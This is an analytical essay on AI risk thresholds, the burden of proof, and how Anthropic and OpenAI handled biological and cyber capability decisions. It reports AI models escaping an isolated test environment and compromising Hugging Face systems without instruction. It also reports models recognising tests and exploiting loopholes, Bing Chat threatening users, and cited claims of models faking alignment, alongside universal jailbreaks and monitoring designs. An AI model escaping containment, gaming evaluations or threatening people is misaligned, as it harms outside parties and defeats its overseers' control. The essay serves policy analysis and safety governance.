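*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, defends probabilities as a useful complement to scenario planning and a way to hold forecasters accountable. A reader of the original essay made the sharper objection that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident in their own claim that restrictions would increase it.

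Their criticism is strongest against estimates of extinction risk. It is weaker against p in the rule above, because developers can at least test what a model can do, and the essay accepts forecasts of AI milestones. But whoever sets a capability threshold still has to make some judgement about q, r and L.

### Who has to prove what

When people disagree about p itself, the decision depends largely on who has the burden of proof. If the developer has it, safeguards stay in place until the developer shows that p is low enough. If those who want the safeguards have it, the model goes without them until someone shows that p is too high.

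The precautionary position puts the burden of proof on the developer. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) describes proposals for developers to make safety cases for new frontier systems, as aviation and nuclear companies do. The argument for this is practical as well as moral. The developer can usually produce the evidence most easily, because it has the model, the test results and the staff who know how to get the most out of the model.

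Narayanan and Kapoor argue that those who call for restrictions must justify them, because a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a serious argument against banning open models or requiring a licence to build one, but it is weaker against a filter that blocks instructions for a biological weapon, because the filter limits most users' freedom very little.

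The standard of proof probably matters more than the burden of proof. Nobody can completely rule out a dangerous capability, so a developer that had to do so could never release a capable model without the safeguards. It may be possible, though difficult, to show that p is below 12.5 percent, but no existing test could show that it is below 0.0125 percent.

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that in systems where damage can spread quickly, the case for strong intervention may weaken as information improves, because by then the intervention no longer works. For example, closing borders early in a pandemic may stop a disease that officials still know little about, but the disease may be everywhere by the time they understand it properly.

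The comparison fits decisions that a developer cannot reverse, such as releasing a model's weights. It fits less well when a company runs the model on its own servers, because the company can add a filter later, although that filter would not undo earlier harm or recover stolen weights.

### The evidence dilemma and evidence-based policy

Policymakers face a version of this problem that Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Acting too early may entrench measures that are useless or even harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to those risks.

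The simple rule omits the danger of entrenchment. Repealing a useless law may take a legislature years, far longer than a company needs to switch off a useless filter. But waiting does not guarantee better evidence. Bengio and colleagues found that reliable testing before release had become harder, because models more often recognise that they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests.

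In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) gave more weight to the danger of acting early. The seventeen academics wrote during the dispute over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. They wanted "highly committal policy" to meet a high standard of evidence, and warned that passing major legislation without clearly understanding the risks could do more harm than good. They called for research on marginal risk, more transparency, early-warning tests and reports of harm after release. They did not say which policies count as highly committal or how much evidence would be enough.

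Without those details, people with very different aims can use the same slogan. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that governments should leave existing regulation alone until they understand the marginal risks of AI. Under that standard, ignorance about the risks is a reason to keep the current rules for as long as the ignorance lasts.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that industries have often demanded more evidence in order to delay regulation. They quote a cancer doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and a 1990 paper that called the science of global warming too uncertain to justify drastic action. They also point out that five of the seventeen academics had industry affiliations that the article did not disclose, including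 one at Meta. A later note acknowledged unlisted affiliations without naming them.

The comparison with tobacco has limits. By 1965 smoking had already killed a great many people, whereas the AI catastrophes in dispute have not happened. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* also observes that some AI leaders emphasise the dangers of their own technology. It offers the cynical explanation that they want regulators to see them as the only people who can solve the problem. An author's financial interests are a reason to check an argument carefully, but they do not show that it is wrong.

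Casper and colleagues argue more persuasively that the evidence itself is biased. Companies choose what to disclose, and lawyers commonly advise them not to put dangers in writing because the documents may be used in court. Researchers tend to study what they can measure. Past records also can't include a kind of disaster that hasn't happened yet. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it. A government that waits for evidence without requiring anyone to collect it may therefore delay acting for a long time.

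Regulators also get evidence from people with policy goals. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments to US federal agencies, distinguishes "issue advocates", who use evidence to narrow the options to the policy they favour, from "honest brokers", who use it to broaden the options.

Casper and colleagues propose treating two kinds of regulation differently. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, and they accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone it. Process regulation governs how developers work, for example by making them register models, assess risks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. They argue that poor understanding is a reason to adopt process regulation, because it produces the missing evidence. They list fifteen such measures. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine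 as of February 2025, and the United States one.

Under the simple rule, process regulation is a way to get a better test, which can be very valuable even to someone who thinks the model is probably harmless. Bommasani and colleagues also wanted more transparency and incident reporting, so the two groups disagree less than their titles suggest. They still disagree mainly about substantive rules, and capability thresholds can involve both kinds of regulation. Requiring developers to test a model and publish the results is process regulation, while forbidding its release without certain safeguards is substantive.

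### Learning through gradual release

Some evidence appears only when people use a model. Developers can release the model to a small group first, watch what happens and then widen access. This lets them find problems that their own testers did not imagine, while few people are exposed. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have publicly committed to staged releases.

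Outsiders learn much less from gradual release when the company keeps its findings to itself. In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot, Bing Chat, that sometimes threatened its users. The chatbot could do little damage, so the whole field could have learned from the episode without much harm. But Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on what had caused it.

The approach is also poor at detecting rare catastrophes. With the illustrative numbers above, even a dangerous model with no safeguards would have a 99 percent chance of causing no catastrophe in ten years. If p started at 10 percent, those ten years would lower it only to 9.9 percent. A company that wants to learn from release therefore has to look for smaller signs, such as failed attacks, successful jailbreaks and suspicious accounts. It also has to keep the model's weights private so that it can reverse the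 release if it finds such signs.

### Resilience instead of limits on models

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that developers cannot easily determine a model's risks before deployment, and that governments should concentrate on resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They reject most nonproliferation, their term for attempts to keep powerful AI in few hands. They use the term to include some fairly ordinary safeguards, such as making a model "forget" dangerous knowledge.

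They propose defences against the later steps of an attack. A bioterrorist needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as advice, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. To defend against cyberattacks, governments can help hospitals, schools and power grids find and fix their weaknesses. These defences work regardless of which model the attacker used, if any.

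In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that restrictions on AI gain little time. They estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the frontier. To maintain a longer gap, governments would need increasingly severe controls on open models and research. Software security is a more hopeful precedent. Automated tools have been better than people at finding software flaws for years. Anyone could download these tools, and defenders came to rely on them.

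Under the simple rule, either of two changes would weaken the case for strict safeguards on a model that is probably harmless. If better DNA screening halved q, the break-even p would double to 25 percent. If attackers could soon switch to a similar open model, one company's safeguards might prevent only a fifth of the danger instead of four fifths, and the break-even p would rise to 50 percent.

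But a few months of protection can still be worth paying for. In the example, six months of safeguards on a model known to be dangerous would cost $50 million and prevent $400 million in expected losses. Defenders could also use the time to prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that limits on access might help in the short run. They also concede that the transition will not be smooth by default and that the US government has done little to build resilience. A developer deciding whether to release a model has to consider the defences that exist at the time.

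### Whether if-then commitments reconcile the two sides

If-then commitments seem to avoid the choice between acting early and waiting for evidence. Bommasani and colleagues proposed a "blueprint" that would match conditions, such as specific model capabilities, to policy responses. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, described this as essentially an if-then commitment and argued that the approach is evidence-based because no restrictions apply until there is evidence for them.

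This postpones much of the cost, although companies have to start building difficult safeguards before they need them. It also moves the argument from predictions about AI to the design of specific tests, where people can make progress. However, the condition "if a model has capability X" doesn't specify how sure anyone must be that the model has it. If a test leaves p at 20 percent, someone who would act at 1 percent and someone who would wait for 50 percent will still disagree, unless they agreed in advance how high p must be to act. Karnofsky calls this the grey zone, where a developer can show neither that the risk is low nor that it is high.

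The developer also has to notice the trigger in time. Bova and colleagues model this mathematically. In their model, evaluators take the most dangerous ability that their tests detect as an estimate of what the system can do. The estimate can be too low but never too high. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, the chance of missing a model that has gone a distance d past the threshold is

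e^(−kd)

where k is the sensitivity of the tests. With k equal to 1, the tests miss 37 percent of models that are one unit past the threshold and 5 percent of those three units past it. Exactly at the threshold, d is zero and they miss every one. The units are arbitrary and real tests can also raise false alarms, but the model shows why detection tends to come late. More sensitive tests shorten the delay, while competition between companies can leave less time to run them or act on the results.

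Governments would add further delay. Transformer warned that legislation might take another 24 months after a model crossed a tripwire. In the illustrative example, two years with a dangerous and unprotected model would cause $1.6 billion in expected losses, enough to pay for sixteen years of safeguards. Transformer therefore argued that the law should require companies to write and keep if-then commitments, but that it was too early for the law to dictate their content.

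Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, his primer for the Carnegie Endowment, was similarly cautious. He called the commitments prototypes and warned that they might not be ready if dangerous capabilities arrived within a few years. (He also disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.)

### Triggers that models have already passed

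*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a short online essay, argues that people have already let the important triggers go by. It imagines a commitment someone might have written in 2020 to pause AI development and work out safeguards if a model appears deceptive or pretends to be aligned with its developers' aims, escapes containment in a toy example, or shows some ability to act as an agent. The essay argues that models have since done all of these things or come close, so companies should pause until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and the companies have put them in place. It adds that whether a model strictly met each condition matters little, because the time to act is when a system looks "potentially dangerous, not definitely dangerous".

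People get used to each new ability, so a safeguard trigger based on a capability that once seemed alarming can look naive by the time a model reaches it. A company under commercial pressure will then find it easy to agree that the old standard was too strict.

The best answer is that some old triggers were poor ones. Karnofsky expected many early tests and safeguards to look ill-conceived after another year or two of learning. For instance, "some degree" of agency now describes ordinary coding assistants, and by itself it fails his requirements for a tripwire because it specifies neither a route to catastrophe nor a test. The triggers on the imagined list were also chosen with the knowledge that models had reached them, and nobody had agreed to them in 2020.

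The proposed response is also far more expensive than a set of safeguards. If a general pause cost $100 billion a year, then with the q and r used above, it would be worthwhile only if the potential loss exceeded $125 trillion, even if the model were certainly dangerous. Someone who expects human extinction will easily accept that figure, but the argument then depends on the very large L that makes the rule unstable. The pause might also never end, since it would last until researchers agreed, and Narayanan and Kapoor think expert consensus on AI risk is unlikely.

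Still, a company should not be able to cancel a trigger just by saying that it knows better now, because it could say that every time. It should have to give evidence of what it has learned about the danger, for example that a test was too easy or that an attack has a bottleneck the model cannot remove. The company should present the cost of the safeguards as a separate reason. It should also publish the model's result under both the old and new standards. The fairest test of the retroactive objection comes from triggers that companies published before any model had reached them.

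## Biological weapons: Anthropic's decision of May 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards, which it had never applied to a model before. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold that requires these safeguards, and that it might remove or adjust them if further testing showed that the model had not crossed it.

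The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that took effect that month let the company keep a model on the weaker ASL-2 safeguards only if it could show that the model was far enough below the threshold. Otherwise the company had to act as though the model had crossed it. A footnote allowed for "a substantial period" in which the company could not rule out the risk, even though models were not demonstrably close to the threshold.

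Anthropic started preparing before it knew how Opus 4 would score. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was below the threshold but had improved somewhat on tests related to biological weapons. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic then decided to apply the safeguards to its next top model whatever its test results. It wanted them in place before it might need them, and wanted to start finding their faults. This made caution much easier, because the company already had working filters when the ambiguous results came in.

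### What the threshold covers

Anthropic called the threshold CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches the threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" create or obtain such weapons and deploy them.

"Significantly help" refers to uplift. Anthropic measured this against the tools available in 2023. The policy does not say how much help is significant.

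People with "basic technical backgrounds" have something like an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. There are many of them, so a model that gave them this ability could greatly increase the number of people able to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve to match. A higher threshold, CBRN-4, covered substantial help to state weapons programmes that already have expert teams.

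The phrase "create/obtain and deploy" covers every stage of an attack, so a model that helps with only one stage may still be below the threshold. The activation report's wording is "obtaining, producing, or deploying", and the "or" could mean that help with a single stage is enough. The difference matters for Opus 4 because testers found it much stronger at some stages than at others.

In practice, the decision was about biological risks. Anthropic concentrated on pandemics because they could do the most damage, and it did not itself test for chemical, radiological or nuclear risks. The US National Nuclear Security Administration tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks, but gave the company only high-level results.

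### The tests of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's system card for the model describes a small controlled trial. Contractors in groups of eight to ten had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

The internet group scored 25 percent on average. People with Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model in the same generation, scored 42 percent, and those with Opus 4 scored 63 percent. Anthropic measured uplift as the ratio of each model group's score to the internet group's, which was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Its threat analysis had suggested that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 or more would create significant additional risk.

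Opus 4 was therefore inside the acceptable range, and every participant made critical errors. Anthropic still judged 2.53 too close to the limit to rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold. Anthropic ruled this out for Sonnet 4, which it released with ASL-2 safeguards.

The trial was too small to give a precise ratio. Anthropic gives margins of 13 percentage points either way for both the internet group and the Opus 4 group. At the extremes of those margins, the ratio could be anything from 1.3 to 6.3, a range that includes both of the company's limits. No result could have reached the upper limit, because with the internet group at 25 percent, even perfect plans would have given a ratio of only 4. Anthropic had an alternative limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, but if that means a gap of 80 points between the groups, it was unreachable too. On that reading, the trial could reassure the company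 but could not have shown that the model was dangerous.

Most of Anthropic's other tests were "rule-out" tests, in which a low score shows that a model is below the threshold. A "rule-in" test is harder to pass, and passing it is evidence that the model has crossed the threshold.

| Test | Level Anthropic looked for | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with people | Up to 2.8: acceptable. 5 or more: significant additional risk | 2.53 |
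| Two long virology tasks, done by the model alone | Below 50%: rule out. Above 80%: rule in | 83% and 72% |
| 33 questions on biological weapons | As good as experts on 27 | Better than experts on 17 |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above it, like earlier models |
| Four sets of questions on laboratory research | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

Opus 4 did pass one rule-in bar, scoring 83 percent on the first virology task, taking the best of five attempts. Sonnet 4 scored 55 percent. But Opus 4 did slightly worse than earlier Claude models on the weapons questions, where Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable. The image questions were no longer useful for this decision, since even Sonnet 3.7 beat the experts.

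Deloitte's biosecurity specialists also spent three days questioning the models. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at certain steps toward a biological weapon but still made errors that would have stopped many real attackers. Some outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before.

### What the safeguards do and what they cost

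Anthropic expects that an amateur would need months of work and dozens of questions to make a biological weapon. It therefore aimed the safeguards at universal jailbreaks, which reliably get past a model's defences across a whole subject. It did not try to stop people from getting single facts that are easy to find elsewhere.

The main defence is a set of real-time filters called Constitutional Classifiers, which at first blocked only a narrow range of content about biological weapons. Anthropic wrote descriptions of prohibited uses, clearly harmless uses, and permissible uses close to the prohibited ones. It then generated artificial examples of each and trained the filters to tell them apart.

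Anthropic also pays outsiders up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak and hires firms to look for jailbreaks on forums and black markets. When it finds one, it can generate many variations and train the filters on them. Under ASL-3, Anthropic also uses more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, mainly from groups without state backing.

The activation report describes the extra computing as "moderate" and says the filters will sometimes block legitimate work, but gives no figure for either. Anthropic's January 2025 research paper on the method reported a 23.7 percent increase in computing and the refusal of an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary traffic. The company says it significantly reduced mistaken blocking before launch.

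Anthropic can exempt scientists whose work triggers the filters. By February 2026, one large life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users also had exemptions. Users of Anthropic's product for classified US government networks could also work without the filters. Each exemption makes the model more useful for legitimate research, but an attacker might steal the exempt account.

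Safeguards became much more restrictive for biologists in 2026, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the public version of its most capable model at the time, "with almost all biology queries blocked". It explained that sophisticated attackers can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. A narrow filter works less well against them, but widening it blocks a lot of ordinary research.

It is harder to say how well the safeguards worked. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that it knew of no universal jailbreak that had become public since the launch. This was better than it had expected, since it had predicted that a highly effective one would be publicly available for at most one day in every five to ten. However, it took longer than it had hoped to fix the jailbreaks it learned of privately. The company had also given less priority to offline monitoring, a slower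 check of past conversations, because the results were not useful enough. The activation report had called this monitoring an important backstop and a way to measure how often people got past the filters. With less monitoring, the company's failure to find successful attacks is weaker evidence that there were none.

There was also a large gap that the February report did not mention. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which draws on the company's next Risk Report, from August 2026, says the filters did not run on contractors' conversations with the models from May 2025 until April 2026. A news report on Webull, a share-trading platform, says Anthropic fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that similar gaps might exist elsewhere.

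### From written plans to laboratory work

Earlier studies had found little uplift. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, summarises two from 2024. OpenAI tested 100 people on tasks related to creating a biological threat and found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild improvement over using the internet alone, and the improvement was not statistically significant. RAND had teams plan attacks with or without a language model and found no significant difference in how viable the plans were. Both studies used models that are now very old, and neither involved laboratory work.

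The tests of Opus 4 did not involve any laboratory work either. Ho and Berg (2025) raised the question a few weeks after the release, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people usually learn by doing the work or watching others do it. Anthropic said that most experts it had surveyed considered tacit knowledge an important barrier, although some thought it was overrated. The company was funding longer studies to find out how important it is.

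In February 2026, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence of high risk, and he mentioned a well-resourced randomised trial whose results were forthcoming. He did not name it, but he may have meant *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026), which appeared that month. It is the largest trial so far of whether language models help novices with complex biology in a real laboratory.

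The researchers, most of them at the organisation Active Site, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mainly undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants spent four hours a day in a laboratory in Massachusetts. They worked alone on five harmless tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions. A random half could use only the internet, and the others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, without safety filters.

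The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter of its level without AI, or raising it to more than two and a half times that level.

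Other results were somewhat better for AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 percent of the internet group. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, though it was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. When the researchers broke the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group was ahead on 21. An analysis they had not planned in advance pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

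The trial might easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, but so few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

How people used the models may explain some of the result. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, which novices have trouble spotting. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense if the hardest part is learning manual techniques.

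The uplift looks much larger on computer-based work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of questions and computer-based tasks. According to the same review of the field, those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The contrast with the laboratory trial suggests that AI already makes it much easier to find and analyse information, but helps much less with doing experiments.

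Trials of more recent models have mostly been smaller. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a virology planning trial in which people using that model made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those using Claude Opus 4.6. The newer model helped more, but its users still made serious mistakes.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial of Beam on a similar written task. Reflection compared Beam with a rival model, Kimi K3, so the trial measured marginal risk and could have found little difference even if both models were dangerous. The result was not statistically significant, and the trial included no laboratory work, although Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

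### How other companies handled the same problem

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025. It treated ChatGPT agent as having reached its "High" biological threshold, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Google DeepMind had similar doubts about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and resolved them with further analysis, but it still kept safeguards on the later Gemini 3 Pro.

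Anthropic had more direct evidence than most AI companies. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), which compared seven companies that July, credited only Anthropic with a trial of this kind. The others had to rely more on tests of the model alone and on expert judgement, which makes it even harder to show that a model is below a threshold based on how much it helps people.

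### Known weapons and novel ones

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its two CBRN thresholds with thresholds for "non-novel" and "novel" chemical and biological weapons. Non-novel weapons use agents that people already know how to make. Novel ones would require new design work, which is much harder but could produce something worse than any past pandemic.

For non-novel weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps most of the old CBRN-3 wording. It drops radiological and nuclear weapons and adds that the weapon must have serious potential for catastrophic damage.

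The novel threshold has changed more. In February it covered significant help to threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, in making weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. By July a model had to be able to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier. This means a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs could use the model in place of one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The new version lowers the required damage to an event comparable to COVID-19, but it counts fewer kinds of help. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers substitution for experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that one.

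Anthropic's position on known weapons has hardened. In February 2026 it said its ASL-3 models "potentially" met the non-novel threshold. It had not repeated the human planning trial with Opus 4.6, its best model, and still cited the 2.53 from Opus 4. It reserved these expensive trials for less capable models that might qualify for weaker safeguards. This saves money, but the models most likely to be dangerous get the least direct testing. The February report also listed 2.8 as the ASL-3 threshold, whereas the 2025 system card had presented it as the top of the acceptable range.

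When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 later in 2026, it treated the model as having the non-novel capability. *Behold Mythos!*, a news article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the company found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use the model to make weapons. Anthropic judged that the next version, Mythos 5.1, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It gave only vetted users direct access to Mythos 5.1 and released a public version, Fable 5.1, with biological safeguards.

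Anthropic has not placed any of these models above the novel threshold, but it has become less sure. It called the decision on Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. Under the February wording, that would have met a large part of the definition, and the main remaining question would have been whether the help extended to weapons far worse than COVID-19. Under the July wording, the test is whether the model can replace a rare specialist, and a model can be very useful to a team without doing that.

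In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from both known and novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty about novel ones. In February it had rated the risk from known weapons as very low. These ratings take the safeguards into account, so the company can rate the overall risk as low even when a model has a dangerous ability.

### Did Anthropic act too early?

The evidence has never shown that Opus 4 posed a high risk, as Karnofsky, who helped run the policy, has said. The laboratory trial strengthens this criticism. It included Opus 4 without filters, and the upper end of its interval, 2.62, is slightly below the 2.8 that Anthropic had considered acceptable, though the two numbers measure different things and are only roughly comparable. For the three core tasks together, the researchers' estimate was only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Small gains on each task could in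 principle multiply to more than this. If three independent tasks each became 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the chance of completing all three would be almost 2.9 times as high. Given the combined estimate, Opus 4 was probably below the threshold, at least for people working alone.

Anthropic could not have known this in May 2025, because the trial had not started. One of its results was above a rule-in threshold, another was near its limit, and specialists saw more risk than before. When a catastrophe would be far worse than the burden of the safeguards, protecting a model that is probably harmless can be the right decision. The filters were also fairly cheap at first, and the company could have switched them off.

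Switching the safeguards off may be much harder than it sounds. Anthropic had said that it might do so if it found that Opus 4 was below the threshold. But when Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, the company had already moved on to Opus 4.6, and a trial of the older model could not show that the newer one was safe. If each model is more capable than the last and good evidence takes nine months to arrive, a company that acts when it can't rule out a danger may never get a chance to reverse the decision. Critics of early action have a fair point that a "provisional" safeguard may in effect be permanent.

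The same delay supports the opposite criticism, that studies of novices with older models understate the danger. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable for estimating the worst case. Their participants had four hours of training in using AI, but a determined attacker could spend months learning to use it more effectively. Participants also worked alone, while the threshold covers groups. According to the 2026 review, people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices because they can ask better questions and judge the answers.

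Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments may create a false sense of security when they count on people lacking tacit knowledge and practical skills. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. One determined person's success is weak evidence of how often others would succeed, and making an explosive is different from making a virus. But one success may be enough for a catastrophe, and an average over 77 students is a poor guide to what the most capable person who might try could do.

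The trial was in some ways easier than a real attack would be. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, simplified some tasks, and never asked anyone to combine the steps into a complete project. Even so, about 94 percent of participants failed to complete the core tasks, which is good evidence that the mid-2025 models could not turn most novices into competent virologists in eight weeks.

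It is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, which Anthropic itself believes can help such people make a known weapon. In September 2026 the American broadcaster WDBO reported that Anthropic had found unnamed users trying to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons. One had asked Claude to help make a virus more harmful.

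## Cyberattacks: OpenAI's Astra in August and September 2026

Developers can gather evidence about a model's hacking ability within days by having it try to break into real software on an isolated computer, whereas good evidence about biological weapons takes months of laboratory work. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached its highest threshold for cyberattack ability. It confirmed this on September 1 and released the model on September 3.

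### The High and Critical levels

Many cyberattacks rely on a vulnerability, a flaw in software that lets someone do what its owner meant to prevent. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Zero-days are flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about, so no fix exists. "Hardened" systems have extra defences that make flaws harder to exploit. The framework that OpenAI adopted in April 2025 has two cyber levels:

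| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, by automating either whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Secure the model. Add safeguards against misuse before external release, and against misaligned behavior before large-scale internal use |
| Critical | Without human help, find zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems and write working exploits; or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets, given only a broad goal | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

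A model at the High level could make familiar attacks much more common. One at the Critical level could create a new kind of threat, in which a single person breaks into military or industrial systems. OpenAI also listed its own infrastructure among the possible targets. If a model can get past the systems that monitor and contain it, the company may become unable to manage its other risks too.

The framework did not specify the Critical standard, and it left much of the High standard open. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, called the High standard "super vague" and said it was unclear how much assurance would be enough. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI also kept the option to release a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

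Models improved quickly after that. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reported that scores on a set of hacking challenges rose from 27 percent in August 2025 to 76 percent that November, across two successive models. The company began planning as though each new model could reach High. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity.

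### Harm before release

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI models other than Astra escaped the environment that was supposed to isolate them and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had reduced the models' safeguards to test their full ability.

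Safety frameworks had mostly treated release, when strangers get access to a model, as the main danger. The incident showed that a model can harm outsiders while its developer is still testing it. It also exposed a conflict between testing a model well and containing it. A hacking model tested without safeguards takes actions on computers, whereas a biology model tested that way produces text for a tester to read.

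OpenAI later tested the safeguards its public products had at the time of the incident and believes they would have prevented it. If so, the company already had good enough safeguards but had not applied them to its own research. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

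A capability threshold alone cannot solve this problem. The developer learns that a model has crossed the threshold by testing it, so the first tests of a dangerous model happen before anyone has classified it as dangerous. At the time of the incident, OpenAI had not classified any model as Critical, the level at which its framework requires the strictest precautions during development.

### August 7: a level OpenAI could not rule out

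After a few days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It published this conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It did not yet claim that Astra had crossed the threshold.

OpenAI immediately tightened its controls on Astra. It required isolated test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened the encryption of its weights. It also started monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements and planned to have government agencies and AI safety organisations test the model.

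This was less than the full halt described in the framework, because work that met the new requirements could continue. OpenAI could reasonably argue that the halt applied only to a model that had reached Critical. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the same doubt triggered the full safeguards. OpenAI took some precautions but decided for itself how far they should go.

### August 18: slower development and a new framework

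Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a wider slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards, often while using tools. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, although smaller runs continued.

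OpenAI said it slowed down because of the Hugging Face incident and the preliminary evidence about Astra. It later attributed the two-week pause specifically to the incident. It then imposed its strictest security requirements on all work with Astra because of the finding about that model. Many research jobs remained paused until staff could move them to more secure systems, and they gave priority to safety research. The threshold slowed development, but much of the slowdown followed an accident that the threshold had not prevented.

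The most expensive new safeguard was monitoring. OpenAI had previously focused its monitoring on the internal uses and training runs that it considered riskiest. It now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, used tools. Detectors check the model's internal activity each time it produces a word or word fragment. They pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any written reasoning.

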